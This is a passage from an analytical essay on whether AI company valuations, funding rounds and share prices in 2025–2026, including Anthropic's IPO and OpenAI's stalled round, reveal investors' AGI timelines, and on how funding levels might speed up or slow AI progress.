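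The $10 trillion is not discounted, which makes a large difference over twenty years. At a 15% discount rate, with AGI arriving in 2043, the same assumptions give about $310 billion. The price of $4.1 billion would then imply at most a 1.3% chance of AGI, close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own estimate. But the chance of capturing so much of the value is a guess, and if it was ten times too high, the price was consistent with a 13% chance.

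They also thought Nvidia's $746 billion valuation looked normal by historical standards, though they conceded that its high price-to-earnings ratio could be weak evidence for AGI. They called the evidence from public markets weak because investors had been poor at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones. They trusted Anthropic's valuation more because its backers were better informed.

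The public prices have held up better. By the first day of Anthropic's listing, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, nearly five times its 2023 value, and Anthropic about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's value had risen more than 400-fold. This doesn't mean that investors changed their minds about AGI, since the new price was about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, which is high but not unheard of for a company growing so fast. It does mean that the 2023 price was a poor guide to what followed, even for chatbots and coding tools. A price that missed the ordinary business by so much can't tell us much about AGI. (In fairness, a small chance of a huge success can be correctly priced, and Anthropic is the start-up people remember because it succeeded.)

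The 2025 essay *Finance and AI Timelines* compared AI developers with each other to avoid guessing what AGI is worth. It attributed OpenAI's higher valuation to ChatGPT's brand and huge number of users. The way the valuation gap with Anthropic closed suggests that the essay was right about what investors were paying for.

| Date | OpenAI's value | Anthropic's value | Ratio of values | Ratio of revenue |
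|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $260 billion | $61.5 billion | 4.2 | Not given |
| December 2025 | $500 billion | About $180 billion | 2.8 | About 2.9 |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.8 trillion | 0.7 | About 0.75 |

The December figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, and the latest valuations from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The revenue ratios are rough because they mix projections with annualized sales, but they are close to the valuation ratios. Investors seem to pay a similar price for a dollar of either company's revenue, so the valuations seem to include little separate judgement about which company will reach AGI first. Still, the company with the better AI also tends to sell more of it, so a high price relative to Anthropic's sales could include some hope of AGI.

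Safe Superintelligence would be the better test, because its 2025 valuation can't have come from ordinary sales. It must have reflected some combination of a small chance of superintelligence and the value of the company's researchers to a larger rival.

The essay's argument about Nvidia is weaker. The essay held that AGI would make Nvidia worthless because AI could design chips itself, while a manufacturer such as TSMC would still be needed. By that logic, the rise in Nvidia's market value from $2.5 trillion to $3.6 trillion would mean that investors had become less likely to believe in AGI. A simpler explanation is that developers are buying more chips. Nvidia could also earn enormous profits for years before anyone replaced its designs.

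Selling products and racing towards AGI turned out to conflict much less than the essay assumed. It predicted that once investors asked for profits, developers would turn to products such as customer service agents, and progress towards AI that can do research would slow because building it isn't profitable. But much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and the same coding ability helps Anthropic build its next model.

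### Why believers may leave little trace in prices

All of these methods assume that people with strong views on AI have enough money and enough reason to move prices. Few investors hold the stronger belief about timelines, and those who do compete with everyone else who buys government bonds, including central banks, pension funds and insurers that hold them for reasons unrelated to AI.

An investor who expects short AI timelines could bet on rising interest rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond rose from 2% to 4%, a bond that pays everything at the end would lose 44% of its value, and she would gain that much. But if the rate fell to 1%, she would lose 34%, and her lender might make her close the bet before rates rose. Based on Andrews and Farboodi's evidence, someone who made this bet around each model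 release would usually have lost money.

She might not want the winnings either, because she won't be able to spend them if she is right about extinction and won't need them if she is right about abundance. The bet benefits her only if other investors come to share her view while money still matters.

Buying AI shares is a much more attractive way to bet on AI. Anthropic's early backers made hundreds of times their money, compared with 44% on the bonds. Belief in short timelines should therefore affect share prices more than interest rates, but share prices are harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that this belief could raise or lower share prices, since rapid growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while fear of extinction lowers share values.

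Anthropic was a private company in 2023, so the public couldn't buy its shares and their price depended on a few negotiations. Someone who thought the company was worth a hundred times more couldn't bid up the price, and sceptics couldn't bet against it.

The listing opened the shares to everyone, but it also brought in buyers with no view on AI. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that index funds may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and quotes an analyst who thinks some buyers simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own a leading AI company. Anthropic's first-day value is also open to argument. The Paypers puts it at $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.8 trillion including those that employees and others have a right to receive.

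Share prices can also fall around the time of good news about AI progress. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of improvement, which should have raised the company's value if investors were pricing in an early AGI. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4%, and prospective buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from at least $1.4 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion. Two weeks later, Anthropic's shares opened at a price that valued the company at $2 trillion. Investors' timelines can hardly have changed that much in two weeks, so most of the movement must have had other causes.

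## Who invested and who held back in 2025 and 2026

Share prices are weak evidence of investors' timelines. The funding deals of 2025 and 2026 allow a more direct check on whether belief in short timelines was bringing in money, because each deal has a date, a price and a list of buyers, and some buyers have publicly explained their reasons.

### Two valuations and the revenue behind them

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money at much higher valuations as the two years went on. The valuations in the table include the new money.

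| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion at $300 billion | $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion |
| September and October 2025 | Employees sold shares at $500 billion | $13 billion at $183 billion |
| February and March 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | $30 billion at $380 billion |
| May 2026 | No new round | About $65 billion at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion | $93.5 billion at about $1.5 trillion |

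Anthropic's figure for May is the $95 billion that CB Insights counted minus the February round. OpenAI's round that closed in March included more than $3 billion from private investors who bought through banks, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026).

Over the whole period, OpenAI's valuation rose about fourfold and Anthropic's 24-fold, but Anthropic's revenue rose even faster. Its annualised revenue was probably around $1.5 billion in March 2025, so investors were paying about 40 times revenue. At the IPO price they paid about 22 times. If investors had grown steadily more convinced that general AI was near and that Anthropic would own it, they should have been willing to pay more per dollar of sales. The lower multiple doesn't rule out growing conviction, because investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company gets bigger and its growth slows.

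Suppliers promised most of the money in the largest private round, the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and both sell computing capacity or chips that OpenAI uses. SoftBank, which had much less to sell to OpenAI, promised the other $30 billion. It is one of the few large investors to cite AI's future abilities as its reason for investing.

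### Investors who cite AGI

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the biggest platform provider within ten years for artificial superintelligence, which he defines as AI about 10,000 times as smart as people. That October SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. The sale is stronger evidence of his conviction than what he told shareholders. Ten years is not a short timeline, although Son expects AGI well before superintelligence. His ambition to lead the industry also assumes that owning a large company will still be valuable after superintelligence arrives.

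Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a much shorter timeline. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) he wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", and then started a hedge fund with the same name. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. It mainly bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, along with stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic.

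One of the best-known investors with a short timeline put most of his fund's money into developers' suppliers. This fits the valuation formula, because a supplier gets paid whichever developer wins, and before general AI arrives. The choice may also be partly practical, since hedge funds mostly trade listed shares and no company devoted to frontier AI was listed before Anthropic.

The venture firm Sequoia Capital uses the term more loosely. In *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026, its partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argued that AI agents able to work on long tasks were already AGI in practice. If so, several companies already sell AGI, and its arrival is mainly a reason to back start-ups that use it. David Cahn, another Sequoia partner, had written in June 2024 that it was a delusion to think everyone would get rich quickly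 because AGI was coming tomorrow.

### Start-ups with little or nothing to sell

Other developers besides Safe Superintelligence have raised money with little or nothing to sell. *The Economist* counted 29 "neolabs", new AI laboratories led by well-known researchers, that had been founded over a two-year period and had raised $23 billion between them. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

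Safe Superintelligence raised $8 billion, about a third of that total. Investors had already valued it at $32 billion before Nvidia supplied $5 billion of the money. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI technology chief, sells a tool for customising models and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. In October 2026 Flapping Airplanes, another neolab, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation from investors including Sequoia and Nvidia, according to Newcomer's *AI Mania Pushes the VC Megafund Model to Its Limits*.

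These are large sums for companies with so few customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic raised about ten times as much in the first nine months of 2026. Investors could have bet on AGI without also buying into an ordinary business, but they put comparatively little into the companies that offered this.

Investors in neolabs do not necessarily have short timelines. If Anthropic or OpenAI builds AGI by 2028, a lab still looking for its first big idea will probably be too late. Backing one makes more sense for an investor who thinks AGI needs several new ideas and five or ten years of research. Cahn explained Sequoia's earlier investment in Flapping Airplanes in roughly these terms. He contrasted spending on ever larger computing clusters with funding longer research projects, based on the view that AGI is two or three breakthroughs away.

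Part of a neolab's price reflects what its researchers are worth to a larger rival. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive.

### Why some venture firms missed Anthropic

Some investors held back for reasons that had little to do with timelines. Newcomer reports that the largest Silicon Valley firms declined to invest when Anthropic raised its third main venture round in 2023. Sound Ventures put in $35 million and Factorial Funds $50 million. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, so even if later share sales diluted Factorial's stake by half, the stake would have been worth around $9 billion at the IPO price.

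That experience probably explains part of the later enthusiasm. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ raised new funds, asked their own investors to invest alongside them and, in some cases, set up special vehicles to make large enough investments in Anthropic. Many of the institutions that invest in venture funds, however, have large paper gains but have received little cash over the past decade. They may hold back from the next fund because they have little to reinvest, however soon they expect AGI.

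### Anthropic's slowdown and its $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran. This figure gives a rough quarterly series when combined with the totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 in Stan's (2026) *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* and the second-quarter figure in 1news.az's *OpenAI fails to raise targeted $30 billion ahead of IPO*.

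| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.1 billion | Not given |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

(Press reports before the amended filing put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.) Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before, so the slowdown was more than the usual drop in percentage growth as a company gets bigger. Revenue still grew by about 46% in three months. At that rate, it would grow about 4.5-fold in a year, which is extraordinary for a company this size but far below the tenfold growth Amodei had described. Tenfold growth needs about 78% a quarter.

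Investors had better reason to worry about the slowdown than about the $80.7 billion loss, because most of the loss was a non-cash charge on convertible notes, as Damodaran found. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion by selling notes that the holders can exchange for 10 million shares, worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $900, the notes are worth $9 billion, because the holders could exchange them for shares worth that much. A company that carries the notes at their current value has to record the extra $8 billion as a loss, though it has paid out no money.

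The loss was large because investors had come to value Anthropic much more highly. Mowshowitz says the notes have in effect already become shares, and he puts the company's first-half cash flow at +$3.9 billion. He adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. The notes did hurt other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because the noteholders get shares at the old price.

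Anthropic lost $104 billion over nine months, so it lost about $23 billion in the third quarter. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was only $567 million, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Further revaluation of the notes probably explains most of the difference.

### The listing of 19 November

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. The banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion and making it the largest IPO ever. Technology and chip companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC invested another $26 billion through a private placement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution*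 (2026). More than a fifth of the combined $119.5 billion came from companies that profit when Anthropic buys computing capacity.

Orders for Anthropic's shares exceeded $500 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Investors often ask for more shares than they want in a popular offering because they expect to receive only a fraction, so true demand was smaller. The company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

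| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | +47% |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the price on 24 November, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low and the record. At the record price, Anthropic was worth about $1.63 trillion, not counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive. Its value rose by roughly $645 billion between 25 November and 3 December, about 1.7 times investors' valuation of the whole company in February.

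The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions stretched valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates, sales by insiders and cheaper open-weight rivals as possible reasons for the fall. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters the day after the debut. Employees and early investors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, about a third as many as the company had sold, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

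Expected buying by index funds helps explain the recovery. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and products that track that index manage more than $800 billion. Traders who expect these funds to buy have a reason to buy first. Insiders will be free to sell up to another 303 million shares on 15 December, so the price could easily fall again for reasons unrelated to AI.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

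OpenAI began looking for money in September, soon after Altman said it would not go public in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reports that investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By the end of the month, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

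OpenAI then had to accept a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion in October. By 31 October the Wall Street Journal had reported that investors had committed only about $11 billion. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion. It planned to have a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates lead the round and to approach wealthy individuals for the rest, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times reported that the round was still open and that OpenAI had given investors more time. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

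The investors who spoke to the newspapers talked about price, losses and how OpenAI had treated them. Some resented that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a favour, according to finanzen.ch. An adviser to wealthy people said none of his clients was interested, which had never happened with an AI developer's round. One investor who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other. When the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 11% below Anthropic's market value. Two days later, after Anthropic's rally, the gap was about 23%.

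The two companies' accounts support that investor's view. OpenAI's revenue grew by only about 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's more than doubled. In its latest quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, 24 times Anthropic's. According to Exame, OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter, and it forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. To meet that forecast, its sales in 2027 would have to average about twice November's rate.

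OpenAI also had enough cash to wait. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's reporting in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the cash it held at the end of September would last more than two years at that pace. SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and other large investors still expected to take part. So investors were arguing more about the price of OpenAI's shares than about whether to fund the company.

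### Meta and the wider fall

Meta's shareholders reacted badly to being asked for money. On 27 October, the company increased its planned share sale to $97.5 billion. According to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), it was selling $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones, and it intends to sell up to another $60 billion gradually from 2027. Meta had spent $2.12 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $10.63 billion a year earlier, and had committed to about $825 billion of future spending.

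Meta has roughly 2.5 billion shares, so the fall of more than 11% in their price cost shareholders nearly $200 billion, about twice what the company planned to raise. Selling new shares at the market price shouldn't by itself make existing shares worth less, so investors presumably lowered their estimate of what Meta's AI spending would earn, though other AI shares were falling too. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so shareholders who disagree with him about preparing for superintelligence can do little except sell.

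Other companies were competing for the same money. SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, and Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion that month. Together with Anthropic's IPO and the first part of Meta's sale, that comes to about $300 billion of new shares in half a year, if Alphabet sold everything it offered. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) reports that some people wondered whether Anthropic's listing would use up investors' appetite for other AI shares. OpenAI may have struggled partly because its potential backers were saving their money for Anthropic. According to Stan, however, Altman told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

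Hof also describes a week in which venture firms kept putting large sums into AI companies while listed AI shares fell on fears about data-centre spending. Private investors may simply have been slower to react, because they can't sell easily and they revalue their holdings only when there is a new funding round. OpenAI's difficulties became public about a week later.

### What the timing can show

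Several things that could affect funding happened within six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Funding | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Reports say OpenAI is close to raising $30 billion | AI shares fall over data-centre spending |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its IPO papers and Meta launches its share sale | AI shares rise |
| 31 October | OpenAI has only $11 billion | Google, Amazon and Intel have reported weak results |
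| Early November | Buyers lower their estimates of Anthropic's value | METR's report shortens forecasts, and the Nasdaq 100 falls 6.4% in a day |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists | US share indexes reach seven-month lows |
| 23 November | Anthropic's shares miss the rally | Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its shares rise 31% |
| 1 December | OpenAI's round is still open | AI shares have been recovering |

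Investors had already turned down OpenAI's terms before METR published its report, so the report can't have caused the shortfall. The report didn't end the shortfall either, since OpenAI was still looking for money almost four weeks after it came out.

The size of the price changes is more informative. Eli Lifland moved his date for a superhuman researcher from around 2030 to 2027. At a 15% discount rate, investors who did the same would value a payoff expected on that date about 50% more. Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell that week instead, but the wider market was also falling, so we can't tell from the deals how many investors had changed their dates.

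A small test in the other direction came around the end of November, when Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), an automated stock alert. At a 15% discount rate, a six-week delay lowers the value of the prize by only about 1.6%. Anthropic's shares still opened about 5% higher on 30 November. A change in timelines would have to be very large to stand out from daily movements of this size.

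A belief that general AI is near should help both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't explain why Anthropic raised over $100 billion in the month that OpenAI struggled to find $20 billion. Their revenue and losses can explain it. But METR found a research speed-up at Anthropic, and OpenAI's own data showed little of one, so an investor with short timelines would also have preferred Anthropic by mid-November. Telling financial motives apart from short timelines would require seeing whether investors fund a developer whose research is speeding up while its sales stall.

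Investors' stated reasons are better evidence than the timing, but they are biased. Investors negotiating a price have a reason to complain about losses, and few would tell a reporter that they were paying a high price because they expected superintelligence. Financial reporters also tend to ask about revenue.

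## How funding speeds up or slows down AI progress

The money that developers raised in 2025 and 2026 may affect how soon general AI arrives. Investors who expect it soon fund developers, who spend the money on compute and researchers and so produce better models. Better models then persuade more investors that general AI is near. If investors instead lose faith, developers buy less compute and models improve more slowly, which seems to confirm the investors' doubts.

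The effect can weaken at every step. When many developers want chips, part of the extra money only raises chip prices. New data centres take a year or two to build. Research has diminishing returns, so doubling its budget doesn't double its pace. And a better model may not impress investors worried about falling prices. Estimates of how much time a given sum saves therefore vary widely.

### What a planner would spend on AI

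Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models part of the loop in three modules. In the AI development module, investment buys chips, chip factories and data centres and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these produce "effective compute", computing capacity adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. In the automation module, more effective compute for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more for running the models provides more "digital workers" to do them. The macroeconomic module combines these workers with people, capital and natural resources to produce the world's output, some of which goes back into AI.

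In GATE, an imaginary social planner, rather than competing companies and ordinary investors, decides how much the world consumes and invests. The planner tries to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. In the default version, it knows in advance how well AI will work, so heavy spending starts long before AI earns much. Expanding very quickly costs extra, which limits early spending somewhat.

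Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The sum is large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, and extra spending now brings it forward by one year, to about ten years away. That extra year is worth $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, but only $12 trillion at the 15% rate in the earlier examples. At the 15% rate, a developer that expected to keep a tenth of the gain would pay at most $1.2 trillion for it.

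Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less than the planner. They first allowed for research benefits that go to other companies, which barely changed the result. Then they assumed an even chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, which lowered investment only to about 15% of world output. That is roughly fifty times the $300 billion or more that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

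Investors may also fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can cheaply automate physical work, or follow one another. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which reason matters most, and they concede that investors may see something the model leaves out. Price competition is a good candidate for that omission, because the model's planner has no rivals and never has to cut prices.

They still count the result as some evidence that, leaving aside the harm AI might do, the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak because the same model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that extremely unlikely, and it astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. When Epoch AI announced the model, *GATE* (2025), it called the huge immediate investment unrealistic and recommended treating the results as qualitative.

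The most useful result is probably that investors who correctly foresee what automation will be worth should spend enormous sums while AI still earns little. Low revenue therefore doesn't by itself show that investors are wrong.

### How much time ChatGPT's release saved

An early attempt to estimate how much time extra funding takes off AI development came in 2023, when the industry was much smaller. It began in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and which OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT.

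Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He thought this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had an impact because people had underestimated what language models could do, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He preferred to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

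Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano could accept that ChatGPT had raised this total by 2% to 5%, but they still disagreed about what effect the money would have.

| Who | What changes | Effect on the arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment in a single year | Less than 1 week sooner |
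| Christiano | 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks sooner |
| Christiano | OpenAI never releases ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks later |
| Habryka | The whole effect of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks sooner |

Habryka thought the extra money would aim at AGI more directly than most AI spending and would therefore do three to five times as much per dollar. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate from 1–4 weeks to 3–20 weeks, which could account for most of the gap. But Habryka called the number behind it a random guess. He also gave some weight to a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense, and he expected the extra investment to attract more.

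Another commenter thought that Habryka's total was far too high and that the major companies together would invest about $50 billion in 2023. If that was most of the industry's spending, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and Christiano's conversion rate would give a speedup of about 8 to 10 weeks. So much of the disagreement could come from what counts as AI investment.

The time saved also depends on how long the boost lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as rising with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If 2% to 5% more investment raised research compute by the same percentage, progress would be 1% to 2.5% faster. A boost that lasted one year would save about four to nine days, close to Christiano's estimate. If AGI were ten years away and the boost lasted the whole time, it would save 5 to 13 weeks, which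 overlaps with Habryka's estimate.

Money that would have arrived a year later anyway gives only a short boost. Christiano was confident that someone else would soon have built something like ChatGPT, which is a reason to estimate a small boost. A later commenter offered some evidence against his view, noting that Microsoft had released a Bing chatbot, probably trained without RLHF, that behaved so badly the commenter considered it commercially unviable.

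The estimates in this dispute, which are measured in weeks, don't apply to 2026. Ten billion dollars is now only about 2% of what AI companies raised from venture investors in the first nine months of the year, and that total excludes the far larger budgets of the biggest technology companies.

### If compute grows more slowly

A lasting slowdown should matter much more than a one-time boost. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how a compute slowdown would affect AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

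In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Because new ideas get harder to find, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing too. Everything therefore depends on compute:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

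Whitfill and colleagues could estimate the constant c because compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

They then applied this to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability is seven years. These delays are more useful than the dates, which are probably too late by now because they assume the long-run trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, and progress has since sped up.

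A funding shortage delays harder tasks longer. Suppose AI can complete eight-hour tasks today and its time horizon doubles every six months. If a shortage of money halves the growth rate after two years, each further doubling takes a year, so the delay grows by six months with each additional doubling a task requires.

| Length of task | Years until AI can do it, normal growth | Years until AI can do it, slower growth | Delay |
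|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.2 | 2.4 | About 2 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2 years |

AI reaches the shorter tasks before the slowdown starts, while most of the progress towards the longest tasks happens at the slower rate.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms across sizes. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the models had used their training compute. They don't consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. If the gains do shrink, delays get longer, rising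 from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. If developers kept hiring at the usual pace, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The most important assumption is that compute, rather than research labour, limits progress. This rules out a future in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without much more compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* allows better models to speed up research and gets very different results. It covers the period between the first automated coder and AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field, during which research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute. With compute doubling every six months, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

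By a rough calculation from its equations, the whole period would last about 22 months instead of 18 if compute doubled only once a year, and about 31 months if research compute stopped growing entirely. A funding shortage would then delay progress by months rather than years, at least once AI could do most of the coding.

METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research supports the second model. But if Tadepalli is right that a good part of the speed-up came from extra research compute, funding matters more than that model suggests. A shortage of money would probably cause the longest delay if it came before AI could do most of the research.

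### If investors demand profits

*Finance and AI Timelines* expected a recession or bear market to cause a funding shortage and push developers from research into products. OpenAI might replace Google's search engine and sell advertisements, which would give it little reason to build better agents. Developers that sell to businesses would need to hire salespeople and spend years fitting AI into their customers' systems. Developers could still eventually build the data centres needed for AGI, but only as fast as their profits allowed.

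OpenAI's finances give a rough idea of how much funding affects AI progress. Its forecasts for 2026 imply spending of about $80 billion against revenue of $35 billion. If it could spend only its revenue, it would have to cut spending by more than half. If compute normally doubles every six months, a cut of that size would set OpenAI back by about seven months, assuming growth then resumed at the old pace. A crash would probably also slow later growth, so the delay would keep increasing.

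A crash in 2027 would take a while to affect AI progress, because OpenAI has cash in reserve and developers have already ordered compute for the next few years. When customers buy less, developers can use some of that compute for research. The main effect might be that fewer data centres are ordered for 2029 and 2030.

One objection to the argument is that developers already sell everything they can. A commenter on the essay pointed out that it's unclear what else would raise revenue, so the quickest way to improve profits is to cut research. But much of the research budget goes to compute, and OpenAI can't easily get rid of the data centres it plans to own.

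Coding tools weaken the argument further because, as Claude Code has shown, they sell well and help with AI research. A developer under pressure to make money could therefore keep improving its models at coding. It would be more likely to give up research with no obvious buyer, and that would slow progress most if AGI needs new ideas rather than better versions of current models.

Richer companies could also take over the funding. Another commenter noted that Google was at or near the front in 2025 while paying for its research out of its profits, and that Microsoft and Amazon could use their profits to fund OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments might step in too, since neither the US nor China would want to lose the race for lack of money.

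This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Meta and Alphabet have since started selling shares too, so a bear market would hurt large companies as well as start-ups. Governments have more money than either, but a rescue would take time to arrange. The same commenter thought that an AI industry run by a few large companies might give supporters of a pause another chance to push for a US-China agreement.

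### When forecasters count their own influence

Developers and investors act on forecasts, so a forecast of short timelines can help bring them about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's Law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

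The comparison is imperfect because chipmakers knew roughly what the next step required, while nobody knows how much money AGI will take. A forecast can attract investment, but that investment may not be enough to build AGI.

The hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started after his essay on AGI by 2027 shows how forecasts can attract money. It probably did less to speed up AI than its size suggests, because it mainly bought listed shares, and buying those usually brings the companies no new money.

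The delay estimates also depend partly on expectations. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its spending through 2030, which assumes that customers and investors will provide the money. If investors lost interest, the slowdown would be sharper than projected.

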